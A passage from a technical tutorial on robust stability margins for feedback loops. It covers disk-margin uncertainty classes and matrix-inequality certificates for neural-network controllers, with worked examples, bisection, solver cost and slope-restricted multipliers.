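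In *Robustness Margins for Linear Parameter Varying Systems*, Schug, Seiler and Pfifer (2017) extended the disk margin to systems whose plant and controller change with a measured quantity such as airspeed, while Δ remains LTI. Engineers usually compute a margin at each of several fixed airspeeds, which ignores the effect of changing speed. Schug and colleagues instead used one time-domain inequality for a flutter-suppression controller on a 6.7 kg flexible aircraft, with airspeed ranging from 20 to 40 m/s and changing by up to 10 m/s each second.

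The gain margin was about 4.6 dB, compared with 4.9 dB for the worst fixed airspeed. Their margin r is α/2 in the notation used here, so their r = 0.27 corresponds to α = 0.54. The solver found a solution only when V depended quadratically on airspeed, and failed when V did not depend on airspeed or depended on it linearly. They imposed the inequality only on a grid of airspeeds, and note that this gives no rigorous guarantee between the grid points.

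### Varying gains, saturation and dead zones

The following examples use σ = 0 and α = 0.353, the values that Junnarkar and colleagues impose in their experiment.

Suppose the actuator's gain g(t) changes over time, so u = g(t)ũ. Then w = δ(t)v with δ(t) = 2(g(t) − 1)/(g(t) + 1), and the L2 gain of this block is the largest value of |δ(t)|. A gain that stays between 0.70 and 1.43 is therefore in the class, however fast it varies.

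The speed of variation matters because a loop can be stable for every constant gain and still become unstable when the gain varies. For example, the loop L(s) = 1/(s(s + 0.1)) has the closed-loop equation ẍ + 0.1ẋ + gx = 0, which is stable for every constant g above zero, so its classical gain margin is unlimited. But if g oscillates between 0.7 and 1.3 at 2 radians per second, it adds energy to the motion, and the amplitude grows by a factor of e roughly every 40 seconds. The loop's disk margin is only 0.10, which guarantees stability for gains between 0.905 and 1.105. Its phase margin is also small, at about 6°, but only the disk margin gives a safe range for a varying gain.

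A saturating actuator follows the command up to a limit and then holds at that limit. When the command is c times the limit, with c above 1, the effective gain is 1/c. This gain stays above 0.70 only while c is below 1.43. Junnarkar and colleagues limit the force in their simulations to 20 newtons, so the actuator, taken by itself, stays inside the class only while the network commands less than about 28.6 newtons. Anyone relying on the margin must show separately that the command stays below this value, for instance by restricting the starting states.

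If the command can be arbitrarily large, the effective gain approaches zero and δ approaches −2. No physical loop has a disk margin above 2 at σ = 0, so a disk margin cannot cover unlimited saturation at this skew. If the plant is unstable, no other method can guarantee stability from every starting point either, because a bounded force cannot bring the plant back from arbitrarily far away.

An actuator with a dead zone fails for small commands instead, because it does not move until the command exceeds a threshold. Below that threshold its effective gain is zero, so δ is again −2, however narrow the dead zone is. The loop may still stay close to its resting point, but the disk margin cannot guarantee that it settles there.

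### Lags and delays

Most actuators respond with a lag. A first-order lag with time constant τ has f = 1/(τs + 1), and the formula for δ gives

δ(s) = −2τs/(2 + τs).

This system is stable, and its magnitude is 2ωτ/√(4 + ω²τ²). The magnitude reaches the bound of 0.353 at ω = 0.36/τ and approaches 2 at high frequencies. A motor with a time constant of 0.02 seconds therefore stays within the bound only up to about 18 radians per second. M_α includes only systems that stay within the bound at every frequency, so it excludes this motor and would also exclude a faster one.

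A pure delay of h seconds has f(jω) = e^(−jωh), which gives

δ(jω) = −2j·tan(ωh/2).

At low frequencies |δ| is small, staying below 0.353 up to ω = 0.35/h. At ω = π/h the delay shifts the phase by 180°, so f = −1 and δ is infinite. Therefore, when σ = 0, no value of α covers even a very short delay.

Most real loops tolerate a short lag or delay because they barely respond at the frequencies where δ is large. The plain class does not account for this because its bound is the same at every frequency.

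### Frequency weights

A *frequency weight* is a known stable filter W whose magnitude at each frequency is at least that of the error. The designer writes the error as W followed by an unknown block with an L2 gain of at most 1. The small-gain condition for an LTI loop then becomes |W(jω)M(jω)| < 1 at every frequency, so the loop must tolerate a large error only at frequencies where |W| is large.

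A weight cannot repair the delay at σ = 0, where δ is infinite at some frequencies. At σ = −1, however, δ = f − 1. For a delay, its magnitude is 2|sin(ωh/2)|, which never exceeds 2. For a lag, it is ωτ/√(1 + ω²τ²), which never exceeds 1. The filter

W(s) = hs/(1 + hs/3.5)

has a magnitude at least as large as both errors at every frequency, for every delay and every time constant up to h.

At σ = −1, M is −T. For the loop with L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10), the condition |WT| < 1 holds at every frequency if h is below 0.258 seconds. The loop therefore remains stable under any constant delay up to 0.258 seconds, close to its true limit of 0.285 seconds. Without the weight, this loop's margin at σ = −1 is 0.49, which is too small to cover any delay.

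The same calculation guarantees stability for lags with time constants up to 0.258 seconds, but the loop remains stable up to about 0.46 seconds. The method is more conservative here because the bound uses only the size of the error and ignores its phase. *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015) covers constraints written for delays, which use more information about the error. Schug and colleagues suggest using such constraints to find delay margins.

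In a stability test for a neural-network controller, the filter becomes part of the known plant model. The filter in the example above adds one state to the plant. The inequality keeps the same form, with a block of gain at most 1.

The experiment by Junnarkar and colleagues also requires a weight. They impose the disk margin on a rigid model of a rod standing on a cart, but they train and simulate with a flexible rod, measuring the position of its tip. At high frequencies the tip moves in the opposite direction to the push on the cart. With the masses they give, the ratio f of the flexible to the rigid response tends to −0.127, and δ at σ = 0 tends to −2.58. The flexible rod is therefore outside the class their certificate covers, so the certificate does not prove that the controller stabilises it.

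The frequency at which the error becomes large depends on the rod's stiffness. The preprint gives Young's modulus for steel as 200·10⁻⁹ GPa, presumably a misprint for 200 GPa. With 200 GPa, the rod leaves the class at about 128 radians per second and resonates near 244. At σ = −1, the error |f − 1| peaks at about 32. A linear controller could cover this error with a suitable weight if |T| stayed below about 1/32 around the resonance, which a controller much slower than the resonance could achieve.

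### Shifted poles and other parameter errors

Suppose the nominal plant is 1/(s − 1) and the real one is 1/(s − 1.2). Both are unstable without feedback, and the real plant diverges slightly faster. Then f = (s − 1)/(s − 1.2), and for σ = 0,

δ(s) = 0.2/(s − 1.1).

The real plant lies outside M_α, even though the frequency response of δ never exceeds 0.18, well below 0.353. δ has a pole at 1.1, so it is unstable. A finite-energy input can produce an output that grows without limit, so δ has no finite L2 gain. Changing the skew σ does not help, because the pole is at 1 + 0.1(1 − σ), which is positive for every σ below 11.

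A linear controller may still be safe here. The Nyquist criterion compares the number of times the Nyquist curve encircles −1 with the number of unstable poles of the loop. Both plants have one unstable pole, and an error below the disk margin at every frequency cannot change the number of encirclements. For a proportional controller with gain k, the disk margin is 2(k − 1)/(k + 1). It exceeds 0.182, the peak of |δ|, exactly when k exceeds 1.2, which is also the gain needed to stabilise the real plant. A neural-network loop has no Nyquist curve, so the designer cannot use this argument.

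The remedy is to give the parameter its own uncertainty block:

ẋ = x + u + w₂, w₂ = ε·(0.2x), with |ε| ≤ 1.

The uncertain term 0.2εx places the pole anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2. The plant is unstable, but the block that multiplies 0.2x by ε has an L2 gain of at most 1, even if ε varies over time. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) uses a plant model that allows such blocks for uncertain parameters, nonlinearities and unmodelled dynamics. A designer can combine them with the disk margin block at the plant input.

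Stable poles can cause trouble too, depending on their damping. If a pole moves from −1 to −1.2, δ = −0.2/(s + 1.1), which is stable with a gain of 0.18, so the plant is inside the class. But consider a lightly damped resonance with denominator s² + 0.18s + 100, and suppose that the real structure is slightly stiffer and has s² + 0.18s + 110.25. The resonance has moved by only 5%, from 10 to 10.5 radians per second. The error is

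δ(s) = −10.25/(s² + 0.18s + 105.125),

which peaks at about 5.6. An uncertain stiffness therefore also needs its own block.

### Fitting the disk to measurements

Engineers can measure the frequency response of several copies of a plant and divide each by the nominal response to get complex factors f. For a chosen skew, the formula for δ converts each factor into a deviation, and α must be larger than the largest deviation. As with the worn valve, the designer wants the smallest set that covers the data.

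Suppose the most extreme measured factors are 0.7, 1.2 and 0.95 − 0.3j. The table compares the α that covers them with the margins of the loop L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10).

| σ | α needed to cover the data | Disk margin of the loop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.304 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.353 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| +1 | 0.429 | 0.40 | 1.07 |

Unlike the values of α, the ratios can be compared across skews. A ratio below 1 means the loop tolerates the whole fitted set, so σ = −1 leaves the most room for unmeasured variations. At σ = +1 the fitted set contains a destabilising factor, even though the loop tolerates all the data at the other two skews.

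Fitting gain and phase errors separately can make α too small. At σ = 0, a gain of 1.3 alone gives |δ| = 0.26, and so does a phase lag of 15° alone. Together they give 0.37, which exceeds 0.353. The designer should therefore compute δ from the complete measured factor, which contains both effects.

When the error grows with frequency, as it does for the Seagate hard disk drives, the designer can plot the largest measured |δ| at each frequency and choose a weight W that stays above the plot. The requirement is then strict only at higher frequencies, where the model is less accurate.

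Frequency responses alone cannot establish membership in M_α. In the example with the shifted pole, |δ| is small at every frequency but δ is unstable, so the designer also needs a physical reason to believe that the error is stable. Tests with small signals do not reveal saturation, and tests with large signals can hide a dead zone, so the measurements should include commands of the size that the controller will send.

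## Testing a trained controller against the disk

Training fixes the controller's parameters, and the designer must then check whether the controller stabilises every plant in the class M_α. Junnarkar and colleagues reduce this question to one matrix inequality, Lemma 3.1 in their preprint. They treat the network much like the unknown block Δ. Each activation function satisfies a simple quadratic constraint, and a solver searches for a single Lyapunov-type function that is valid for every behaviour the constraints allow.

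The training method does not matter. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) propose a closely related test for controllers without memory and point out that its guarantee does not depend on the optimiser used to train the controller.

### The network as a linear system with activations

A feedforward network alternates between two operations. It multiplies a list of numbers by a weight matrix, and then applies an activation function to each number in the result. Common activation functions are tanh and ReLU, where ReLU(v) is v for positive v and 0 otherwise. Only the activations are nonlinear, so we can collect them in one block and leave a linear system behind:

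ẋ_k = A_k x_k + B_kw w_k + B_ky y

v_k = C_kv x_k + D_kvw w_k + D_kvy y

ũ = C_ku x_k + D_kuw w_k + D_kuy y

w_k = φ(v_k)

Here y is the measurement, ũ is the command, and the vector x_k is the controller's memory. The vector v_k contains the inputs to the activations, and w_k contains their outputs. Junnarkar and colleagues call this controller a recurrent implicit neural network (RINN). It is recurrent because it has the memory x_k, and implicit because v_k may depend on w_k, which depends on v_k.

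Take a feedforward network with two hidden layers and no biases:

w₁ = φ(W₀y), w₂ = φ(W₁w₁), ũ = W₂w₂.

It has no memory, so all the matrices that involve x_k disappear. Stacking w₁ and w₂ into w_k gives the remaining four, where a semicolon starts a new row:

D_kvy = [W₀; 0], D_kvw = [0, 0; W₁, 0], D_kuw = [0, W₂], D_kuy = 0.

The first row of v_k is then W₀y and the second is W₁w₁, as in the original network. Each further layer adds a weight matrix just below the diagonal of D_kvw. The conversion is exact. Junnarkar and colleagues note in their work on dissipativity that a designer can train the network in its usual form and convert it only for the test.

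### A unique command for every measurement

In the general form, the controller has to solve the equation

w_k = φ(C_kv x_k + D_kvw w_k + D_kvy y)

at every instant. The controller is *well-posed* if this equation has exactly one solution for every x_k and y. A feedforward network always meets this condition, because computing the layers in order gives the solution.

If a network has loops between its activations, the equations for those activations may have no solution or more than one. For example, a single ReLU that receives twice its own output plus a constant c must satisfy w = ReLU(2w + c). This equation has two solutions, w = 0 and w = 1, when c = −1 and none when c = 1.

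Calafiore and El Ghaoui's test replaces each entry of D_kvw with its absolute value. If the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is below 1, there is exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it. An easier check is that the absolute values in each row add up to less than 1.

The work on dissipativity uses a different condition, which requires a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries such that

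ΛD_kvw + D_kvwᵀΛ − 2Λ ≺ 0,

where "≺ 0" means that all eigenvalues are negative. This condition accepts every network that passes the eigenvalue test, and some others. For a single activation w = φ(dw + c), the eigenvalue test requires |d| < 1, but the matrix condition requires only d < 1. With d = −2 and a ReLU, the equation does have a unique solution, which is c/3 for positive c. However, repeated substitution does not find it. For c = 1, starting from w = 0, it alternates between 1 and 0 forever, so the controller's software needs a better equation solver.

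### Biases and the resting point

Most neural networks also have biases, which are constants added before each activation and at the output. A bias can make the controller issue a command even when the measurement is zero, and the loop then settles somewhere other than zero. Lemma 3.1 assumes that the loop rests at zero, so Junnarkar and colleagues use networks without biases.

This restriction may reduce performance. In the flexible-rod experiment from the work on dissipativity, an ordinary fully connected network earned more reward than an unconstrained RINN. Possible explanations are the missing biases and difficulties in training the RINN.

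Deleting the biases from a trained network changes the controller, so the designer would have to evaluate its performance again. Calafiore and El Ghaoui instead keep the biases, find the equilibrium of the closed loop, and measure every signal as a deviation from it. The slopes of tanh and ReLU lie between 0 and 1, so the change in an activation's output is always between zero and the change in its input. Measured this way, the activations therefore satisfy the same constraint as activations without biases, and the test uses the same matrices.

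Their result assumes that the plant is known exactly. For a class of plants, shifting the origin to the equilibrium works only if the command there is zero. For example, the plant ẋ = x + u with the controller ũ = 0.5 − 2x − tanh(x) has a nominal equilibrium at x ≈ 0.25, where the command is about −0.25. If the actuator delivers only 70% of each command, the equilibrium moves to x ≈ 0.33, so no certificate can prove that this loop settles at 0.25.

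If a controller has no memory and the plant should rest at zero with no command, the designer can correct a nonzero output at zero measurement by subtracting it from the network's output at every measurement. The command at zero measurement is then zero for every plant in the class, and the biases inside the network can stay. Because the subtraction shifts every command by the same constant, the designer should check the controller's performance again.

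### Bounding the activations

For any input v, the output w = tanh(v) has the same sign as v and is never larger in magnitude. The same is true of ReLU, except that its output can also be zero. In both cases w lies between 0 and v, so

w(v − w) ≥ 0.

Engineers say such a function lies in the *sector* [0, 1], because its graph stays between the horizontal axis and the line w = v. This constraint holds at every instant, unlike the one on Δ.

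Besides tanh and ReLU, the sector contains many other functions, including the function that always outputs zero, the function that returns its input unchanged, and functions that switch between the two over time. A certificate must cover all of these, so the test may reject a stable controller. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak make this point in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026), which uses quadratic constraints only for the unknown parts of the plant.

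The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−v)), does not fit the sector because it equals 1/2 at v = 0, so the designer has to shift it first. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope ℓ instead of setting them to zero, fits the narrower sector [ℓ, 1]. Calafiore and El Ghaoui allow for such lower limits in their test.

### The matrix inequality

The next step is to connect the plant, the controller and the unknown block. The nominal plant is

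ẋ_p = A_p x_p + B_p u, y = C_p x_p.

As before, the plant receives u = ũ + w_p, where w_p is the output of Δ and v_p = ũ + ((1 + σ)/2)w_p is its input. The subscript p now distinguishes these signals from those of the activations. Let x contain both the plant state x_p and the controller state x_k. Substituting the controller's equations gives

ẋ = Ax + B₁w_p + B₂w_k

v_p = E_p x + ((1 + σ)/2)w_p + D_kuw w_k

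v_k = E_k x + D_kvw w_k

with

A = [A₀, B_p C_ku; B_ky C_p, A_k], where A₀ = A_p + B_p D_kuy C_p

B₁ = [B_p; 0], B₂ = [B_p D_kuw; B_kw]

E_p = [D_kuy C_p, C_ku], E_k = [D_kvy C_p, C_kv].

The test looks for a function V = xᵀXx, where X is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. It also looks for two diagonal matrices of non-negative multipliers, Λp for the channels of Δ and Λk for the activations. Together they have to satisfy

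V̇ + α²v_pᵀΛp v_p − w_pᵀΛp w_p + 2w_kᵀΛk(v_k − w_k) ≤ 0

for all vectors x, w_p and w_k. The terms with Λp come from the gain bound on Δ, and the last term comes from the sector. Each channel and each activation has its own multiplier because each satisfies its constraint separately.

The left-hand side is a quadratic form in (x, w_p, w_k), so the condition means that the form's symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The blocks of this matrix are as follows.

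| Block | Expression |
|---|---|
| x with x | AᵀX + XA + α²E_pᵀΛp E_p |
| x with w_p | XB₁ + α²((1 + σ)/2)E_pᵀΛp |
| x with w_k | XB₂ + α²E_pᵀΛp D_kuw + E_kᵀΛk |
| w_p with w_p | −(1 − α²(1 + σ)²/4)Λp |
| w_p with w_k | α²((1 + σ)/2)Λp D_kuw |
| w_k with w_k | ΛkD_kvw + D_kvwᵀΛk − 2Λk + α²D_kuwᵀΛp D_kuw |

Each of the three diagonal blocks must have no positive eigenvalue, and a designer can check these conditions before running a solver.

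The block for the state x contains AᵀX + XA, which gives the rate of change of V when all the activations output zero and there is no error at the plant input. The other term in this block is never negative, so the test can pass only if V does not grow in this reduced loop. A plain feedforward network has no memory and its D_kuy is zero, so A is simply A_p. Such a network therefore fails the test on every unstable plant, whatever its weights. It also fails on the rigid cart model that Junnarkar and colleagues use, because a cart with no force on it keeps rolling, so the fully connected network in their experiment could not have passed on that model. To pass on such plants, a controller needs a linear path from measurement to command, either direct or through its memory.

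The block for the plant-input error w_p requires α ≤ 2/|1 + σ| whenever Λp is positive, so the set D(α, σ) must be a disk or a half-plane.

The block for the activations w_k contains the matrix from the well-posedness condition plus a term that is never negative. If the whole inequality holds strictly, the well-posedness condition also holds with Λ = Λk, so it needs no separate check.

The off-diagonal blocks describe how the errors and activations affect the state. The solver chooses X, Λp and Λk so that the diagonal blocks outweigh the off-diagonal ones. The term E_kᵀΛk can cancel part of XB₂, so the test can use an activation's stabilising effect on the loop.

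For a given controller and α, every block is linear in X, Λp and Λk. The search is therefore a semidefinite program, which is convex, so a solver does not get stuck at a poor local solution. Multiplying all three matrices by the same positive number leaves the inequality true, so the designer should fix the scale, for example by requiring every eigenvalue of X to be at least 1.

### The proof

Suppose a solver has found X, Λp and Λk. Take any plant in M_α and any starting state, and follow the loop's signals from time 0 to time T.

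1. Inserting the actual signals into the inequality gives, at every instant, V̇ ≤ −(α²v_pᵀΛp v_p − w_pᵀΛp w_p) − 2w_kᵀΛk(v_k − w_k).
2. The last term is never positive, since each activation satisfies w(v − w) ≥ 0 and its multiplier is non-negative. Dropping it leaves a valid inequality.
3. Integrating from 0 to T gives V(x(T)) − V(x(0)) ≤ −∫(α²v_pᵀΛp v_p − w_pᵀΛp w_p).
4. The integral on the right is not negative, since the energy of each channel of w_p up to time T is at most α² times the energy of the same channel of v_p.
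5. Therefore V(x(T)) ≤ V(x(0)).

Because X has only positive eigenvalues, V grows in every direction away from zero. A bound on V therefore also bounds the state, and a loop that starts close to zero stays close to zero. The proof assumes that the loop's equations have a solution for the given plant. In their work on dissipativity, Junnarkar and colleagues prove a more general version that also bounds the effect of outside disturbances.

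### Strict and non-strict inequalities

Because Lemma 3.1 uses "≤ 0", the proof shows only that V never exceeds its starting value, not that the state returns to zero.

For example, suppose the plant includes a frictionless pendulum that the actuator cannot push and the sensor cannot detect. The pendulum's energy, x₁² + x₂² in suitable units, stays constant. If the rest of the loop passes the test, adding this energy to V adds only rows and columns of zeros to the matrix, so the non-strict inequality still holds even though the pendulum never stops swinging.

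A strict inequality, "≺ 0", excludes this case. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix is then a negative number −ε, and the same steps give

V(x(T)) + ε∫(|x|² + |w_p|² + |w_k|²) ≤ V(x(0)).

The integral stays below V(x(0))/ε however long the loop runs, so x, w_p and w_k all have finite energy. So does ẋ, because it is a linear combination of them. A signal tends to zero if it and its derivative both have finite energy, so the state converges to zero from every starting point and for every plant in the class.

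If Δ has no memory, its gain bound holds at each instant, so V falls continuously and the state decays exponentially. Calafiore and El Ghaoui obtain a chosen decay rate for a known plant by adding κX, with κ > 0, to the block for x. The inequality then implies that V falls at least as fast as e^(−κt). This method does not directly apply when Δ has memory, because V may then rise for a while.

Anyone running the test should therefore impose the strict form. In practice, this means fixing the scale of X and requiring every eigenvalue of the matrix to be below a small negative number.

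### A worked example

The plant ẋ = x + u is unstable without control. The controller is ũ = −2x − tanh(x), and σ = 0. The controller has one activation, with v_k = x and w_k = tanh(x), so the closed loop is

ẋ = −x + w_p − w_k

v_p = −2x + w_p/2 − w_k.

In the general notation, A = −1, B₁ = 1, B₂ = −1, E_p = −2, E_k = 1, D_kuw = −1 and D_kvw = 0.

To certify α = 0.6, try X = 1, Λp = 0.8 and Λk = 0.5. The product α²Λp is 0.288. The diagonal entries of the matrix are

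- x with x: −2 + 4(0.288) = −0.848
- w_p with w_p: −0.8 + 0.288/4 = −0.728
- w_k with w_k: −2(0.5) + 0.288 = −0.712

and the entries off the diagonal are

- x with w_p: 1 − 0.288 = 0.712
- x with w_k: −1 + 2(0.288) + 0.5 = 0.076
- w_p with w_k: −0.288/2 = −0.144.

A symmetric 3 × 3 matrix has only negative eigenvalues if its top-left entry is negative, the determinant of its top-left 2 × 2 block is positive, and its full determinant is negative. Here the top-left entry is −0.848. The 2 × 2 determinant is 0.848 × 0.728 − 0.712² = 0.110, and the full determinant is −0.072. The strict inequality therefore holds, and the largest eigenvalue is about −0.07.

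Given these three numbers, the controller provably stabilises every plant in M_0.6 from every starting point. The class includes every gain that stays between 0.54 and 1.86, whether it is constant or varies over time.

### Finding the largest certified margin

The designer may also want to find the largest α for which the guarantee holds. The solver cannot treat α as another unknown, because the product α²Λp would make the inequality nonlinear. Junnarkar and colleagues instead suggest *bisection*, which repeats the test at different values of α.

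Bisection works because a certificate for one α also holds for every smaller α. Reducing α only reduces the nonnegative term α²v_pᵀΛp v_p, so the values of α that pass form an interval starting at zero. If the test fails even at α = 0, it has not shown that the controller stabilises the nominal plant.

At σ = 0, the search starts with the interval from 0 to 2. In the worked example, the test fails at 1, passes at 0.5, fails at 0.75, passes at 0.625, fails at 0.6875 and passes at 0.656. Each test halves the interval, so ten tests determine the certified margin to within 0.002.

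In this example, algebra gives the exact limit, α = 2/3. The first half of the argument shows that no certificate exists above it. At σ = 0, a disk with α above 2/3 contains some gain g slightly below 1/2. The sector contains the function that always outputs zero. With these two choices, the loop is

ẋ = x − 2gx = (1 − 2g)x,

which grows without limit. A certificate would prove that this loop is bounded, so there cannot be one.

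The second half shows that every smaller α passes. With X = 1, Λp = 0.75, Λk = 0.5 and α = 2/3, the left-hand side of the inequality is

−(2/3)(x − w_p)² + (1/3)(x − w_p)w_k − (2/3)w_k².

This expression is never positive, and it is zero only when w_p = x and w_k = 0, which gives v_p = −1.5x. Reducing α below 2/3 subtracts 0.75(4/9 − α²)v_p² from the expression, which makes it negative there too, unless x is zero. The same X, Λp and Λk therefore satisfy the strict inequality for every α below 2/3.

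At α = 2/3, only the non-strict inequality holds. With w_p = x and w_k = 0, the loop equation becomes ẋ = 0, so the state and V stay constant.

### Testing only at the operating point

A common shortcut is to replace the network with its slope at the operating point and calculate the disk margin of the resulting LTI loop. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so the controller becomes ũ = −3x. Then L = 3/(s − 1) and

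S − 1/2 = (s − 4)/(2(s + 2)).

This expression has its largest magnitude, 1, at zero frequency. The linearised margin is therefore α = 1, which suggests that the gain may fall to 1/3. The certified margin of 2/3 allows it to fall only to 1/2.

Suppose the real actuator has a gain of 0.45. The closed loop is then

ẋ = x + 0.45(−2x − tanh(x)) = 0.1x − 0.45 tanh(x).

Near zero, tanh(x) is approximately x, so ẋ ≈ −0.35x and the loop is stable. For large x, tanh(x) stays close to 1 while 0.1x keeps growing. The two terms balance at |x| ≈ 4.5, and the state grows without limit from any starting point beyond that.

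The range of safe starting points shrinks as the gain falls:

| Actuator gain | Loop diverges if \|x\| starts above |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | never |
| 0.49 | 24.5 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 0.40 | 1.9 |
| 0.35 | 0.7 |

This happens because the controller's effective gain depends on signal size. The ratio of command to state is −3 near zero but approaches −2 for large states, where tanh adds almost nothing to the ratio. Linearisation uses −3 everywhere, whereas the certificate has to cover both values because the sector includes slopes of 0 and 1.

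Simulations can miss the problem in the same way. At a gain of 0.45, a thousand runs from starting points between −4 and 4 would all settle. The linearised margin is correct for small motions, and it may be enough if the designer can show separately that the state stays small. A local certificate, which covers only a limited region, can prove this.

In this example, the certified margin equals the true margin, because gains slightly below 1/2 destabilise the loop when it starts far from the operating point. With more activations, the certified margin may be smaller than the true one. The certified margin can never exceed the linearised margin, because the sector also contains the straight line with the activation's slope at the operating point.

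The same reasoning gives a quick preliminary check. For any fixed slopes between 0 and 1, the designer can calculate the disk margin of the resulting LTI loop, and the certified margin cannot exceed it. In the example, a slope k gives α = 2(1 + k)/(3 + k), which falls from 1 at k = 1 to 2/3 at k = 0. If any choice of slopes gives a margin below the requirement, the controller will fail certification and the designer need not run the solver. But good margins at all fixed slopes do not prove stability, since the slopes can change while the loop runs.

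A controller with ReLU activations and no biases generally cannot be linearised at the loop's equilibrium, because the equilibrium is at zero, where a ReLU has a corner. The sector test still applies. For the controller ũ = −2x − ReLU(x), it uses the same matrices as for tanh and gives the same certified margin of 2/3.

### Size of the computation

If the loop has n states in total, n_u plant inputs and n_φ activations, the solver has to find

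n(n + 1)/2 + n_u + n_φ

numbers, and the matrix has n + n_u + n_φ rows. In the cart experiment by Junnarkar and colleagues, the rigid plant has two states and one input, and the controller has two states and 16 activations. This gives 27 unknowns and a 21 × 21 matrix, which is a small problem.

The work grows much faster than the number of unknowns. If the controller has as many states as the plant, n_p, Junnarkar and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations as proportional to

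(n_p² + n_φ)²(n_p + n_φ)².

For a small plant and a large network, the work grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of activations, so doubling the activations multiplies the work by about 16. A network with two layers of 256 units has 32 times as many activations as the controller in the experiment, so the test would take about a million times as many operations.

Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, reports solver times for a related test. That test applies to discrete-time plants without an unknown block and describes each ReLU exactly, so the times indicate only the order of magnitude for Lemma 3.1. Korda ran the commercial solver MOSEK on a laptop, using randomly generated linear plants and networks with one hidden layer.

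| Plant states | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 s | 1.20 s | 3.85 s | 59.04 s |
| 20 | 0.94 s | 10.95 s | 31.77 s | – |
| 30 | 1.38 s | 15.41 s | 59.42 s | – |
| 50 | 45.77 s | – | – | – |

A dash means the software that prepares the problem for the solver needed more than two hours. The times in the table exclude this preparation, which sometimes took longer than solving the problem. Korda expects a purpose-built program could shorten it considerably.

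Depth was less of an obstacle. With 10 plant states and 20 neurons per layer, the solver took 0.42 seconds for one layer and 16.2 seconds for 30 layers (600 neurons).

*A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019) describes a method that uses the modular structure of a network to handle larger networks, with roughly five thousand neurons, but gives more conservative results. The method bounds a network's outputs for given inputs, but a stability test would also have to include the plant.

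Korda's test certified every stable loop in these experiments. But Korda also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every linear discrete-time plant and every ReLU network, whether the closed loop is stable. Any given test will therefore fail to certify some stable loops, no matter how long it runs.

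## When the test fails

If the solver finds no certificate, the loop may still be stable for every plant in M_α. The test's constraints may admit unstable behaviours that the loop cannot produce, or the proof may need a function V outside the family that the solver searches. Before changing the controller, a designer should find out how much of the shortfall comes from the test.

### Bracketing the true margin

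The certified margin is a lower bound on the true margin. The L2 gain of any perturbation that destabilises the loop is an upper bound.

The first such perturbation is the linearised loop's worst-case filter. If the filter's δ slightly exceeds the linearised margin, even a tiny disturbance makes the real loop move away from its resting point, so the true margin cannot exceed the linearised margin.

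Simulations from distant starting points can lower this upper bound. In the earlier example with ũ = −2x − tanh(x), a run starting at x = 25 diverges at an actuator gain of 0.49. That gain corresponds to δ = −0.685, so this run lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.685, close to the certified 0.667.

For a systematic search, the designer picks types of perturbation whose L2 gain is easy to calculate, such as constant gains, switching gains and first-order filters. An optimiser then adjusts the perturbation and the starting state together to make the final state as large as possible. A state that is large at the end of a finite run may still shrink later, so the designer should confirm that the growth continues.

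Some counterexamples give no information about the true margin. If a solver or a search finds a point where a particular V rises, that shows only that this V does not work. A destabilising slope between 0 and 1 is also uninformative if the activation never has that slope in operation. In that case, only a tighter description of the activation will help.

If the upper bound is below the requirement, the controller has to change. If the requirement lies between the lower and upper bounds, a sharper test may show whether the controller meets it.

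### A stable loop that the sector test rejects

Take the plant ẍ + 2ẋ + x = u, a damped spring, with the controller ũ = −c·tanh(x), which acts as a second spring that softens at large displacements. The nominal loop is stable for every positive c because damping dissipates the energy stored in the two springs and the moving mass.

The sector test nevertheless fails on the nominal plant when c is above 8. With one activation and no plant error, the strict test passes exactly when the real part of 1 + cG(jω) is positive at every frequency, where G(s) = 1/(s + 1)². The real part of G(jω) has a minimum of −1/8 at ω = √3, so the limit on c is 8.

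At c = 20, no other choice of V would help, because the sector includes slopes that switch over time, and some of these make the motion grow. Suppose the slope is 0 for 0.9 seconds after the position crosses zero, then 1 until the next crossing, about 0.4 seconds later. The second spring then barely resists the mass on the way out but pulls it back hard, and the speed at each crossing is 12% higher than at the one before. A tanh cannot behave like this, because its output depends only on the present position.

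The remedy is to add the energy of the second spring to V:

V = 1.5x² + xẋ + 0.5ẋ² + 20 ln cosh(x).

This V also covers errors at the plant input. Write φ = tanh(x) and take σ = 0, so that v = −20φ + w/2. Direct calculation gives

V̇ = −x² − ẋ² − 20xφ + (x + ẋ)w.

The terms −x² + xw and −ẋ² + ẋw are each at most w²/4, and xφ is at least φ². Therefore

V̇ + 0.6(0.25²v² − w²) ≤ −5φ² − 0.75φw − 0.09w²,

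and the right-hand side is never positive. The signals φ and w have finite energy, so the stable plant receives an input of finite energy and settles. The controller thus has a margin of at least 0.25.

The linearised loop has L = 20/(s + 1)² and a disk margin of 0.447. The true margin lies between 0.25 and 0.447, so it is still unclear whether the loop meets the requirement of 0.353. However, the loop is far from the total failure that the sector test suggested.

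### Slope restrictions and Zames–Falb multipliers

A *slope restriction* bounds how fast an activation's output can change with its input, whereas the sector bounds only the ratio of output to input. Tanh and ReLU both have slopes between 0 and 1.

One way to use the restriction is to compare activations. If neurons i and j have the same activation function, then at every instant

(w_i − w_j)[(v_i − v_j) − (w_i − w_j)] ≥ 0.

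Each pair of activations can have its own multiplier. The 16 activations in the cart experiment form 120 pairs, and their multipliers add unknowns to the search but no states to the loop.

A *Zames–Falb multiplier* compares an activation with its own past. Let q = v − w be the activation's input minus its output. Because of the slope restriction, w never falls when q rises. Two signals related in this way match best when neither is delayed, so for every delay τ the integral of w(t)q(t) is at least that of w(t)q(t − τ). Averaging over delays gives

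∫ w(t)[q(t) − ∫ h(τ)q(t − τ)dτ]dt ≥ 0

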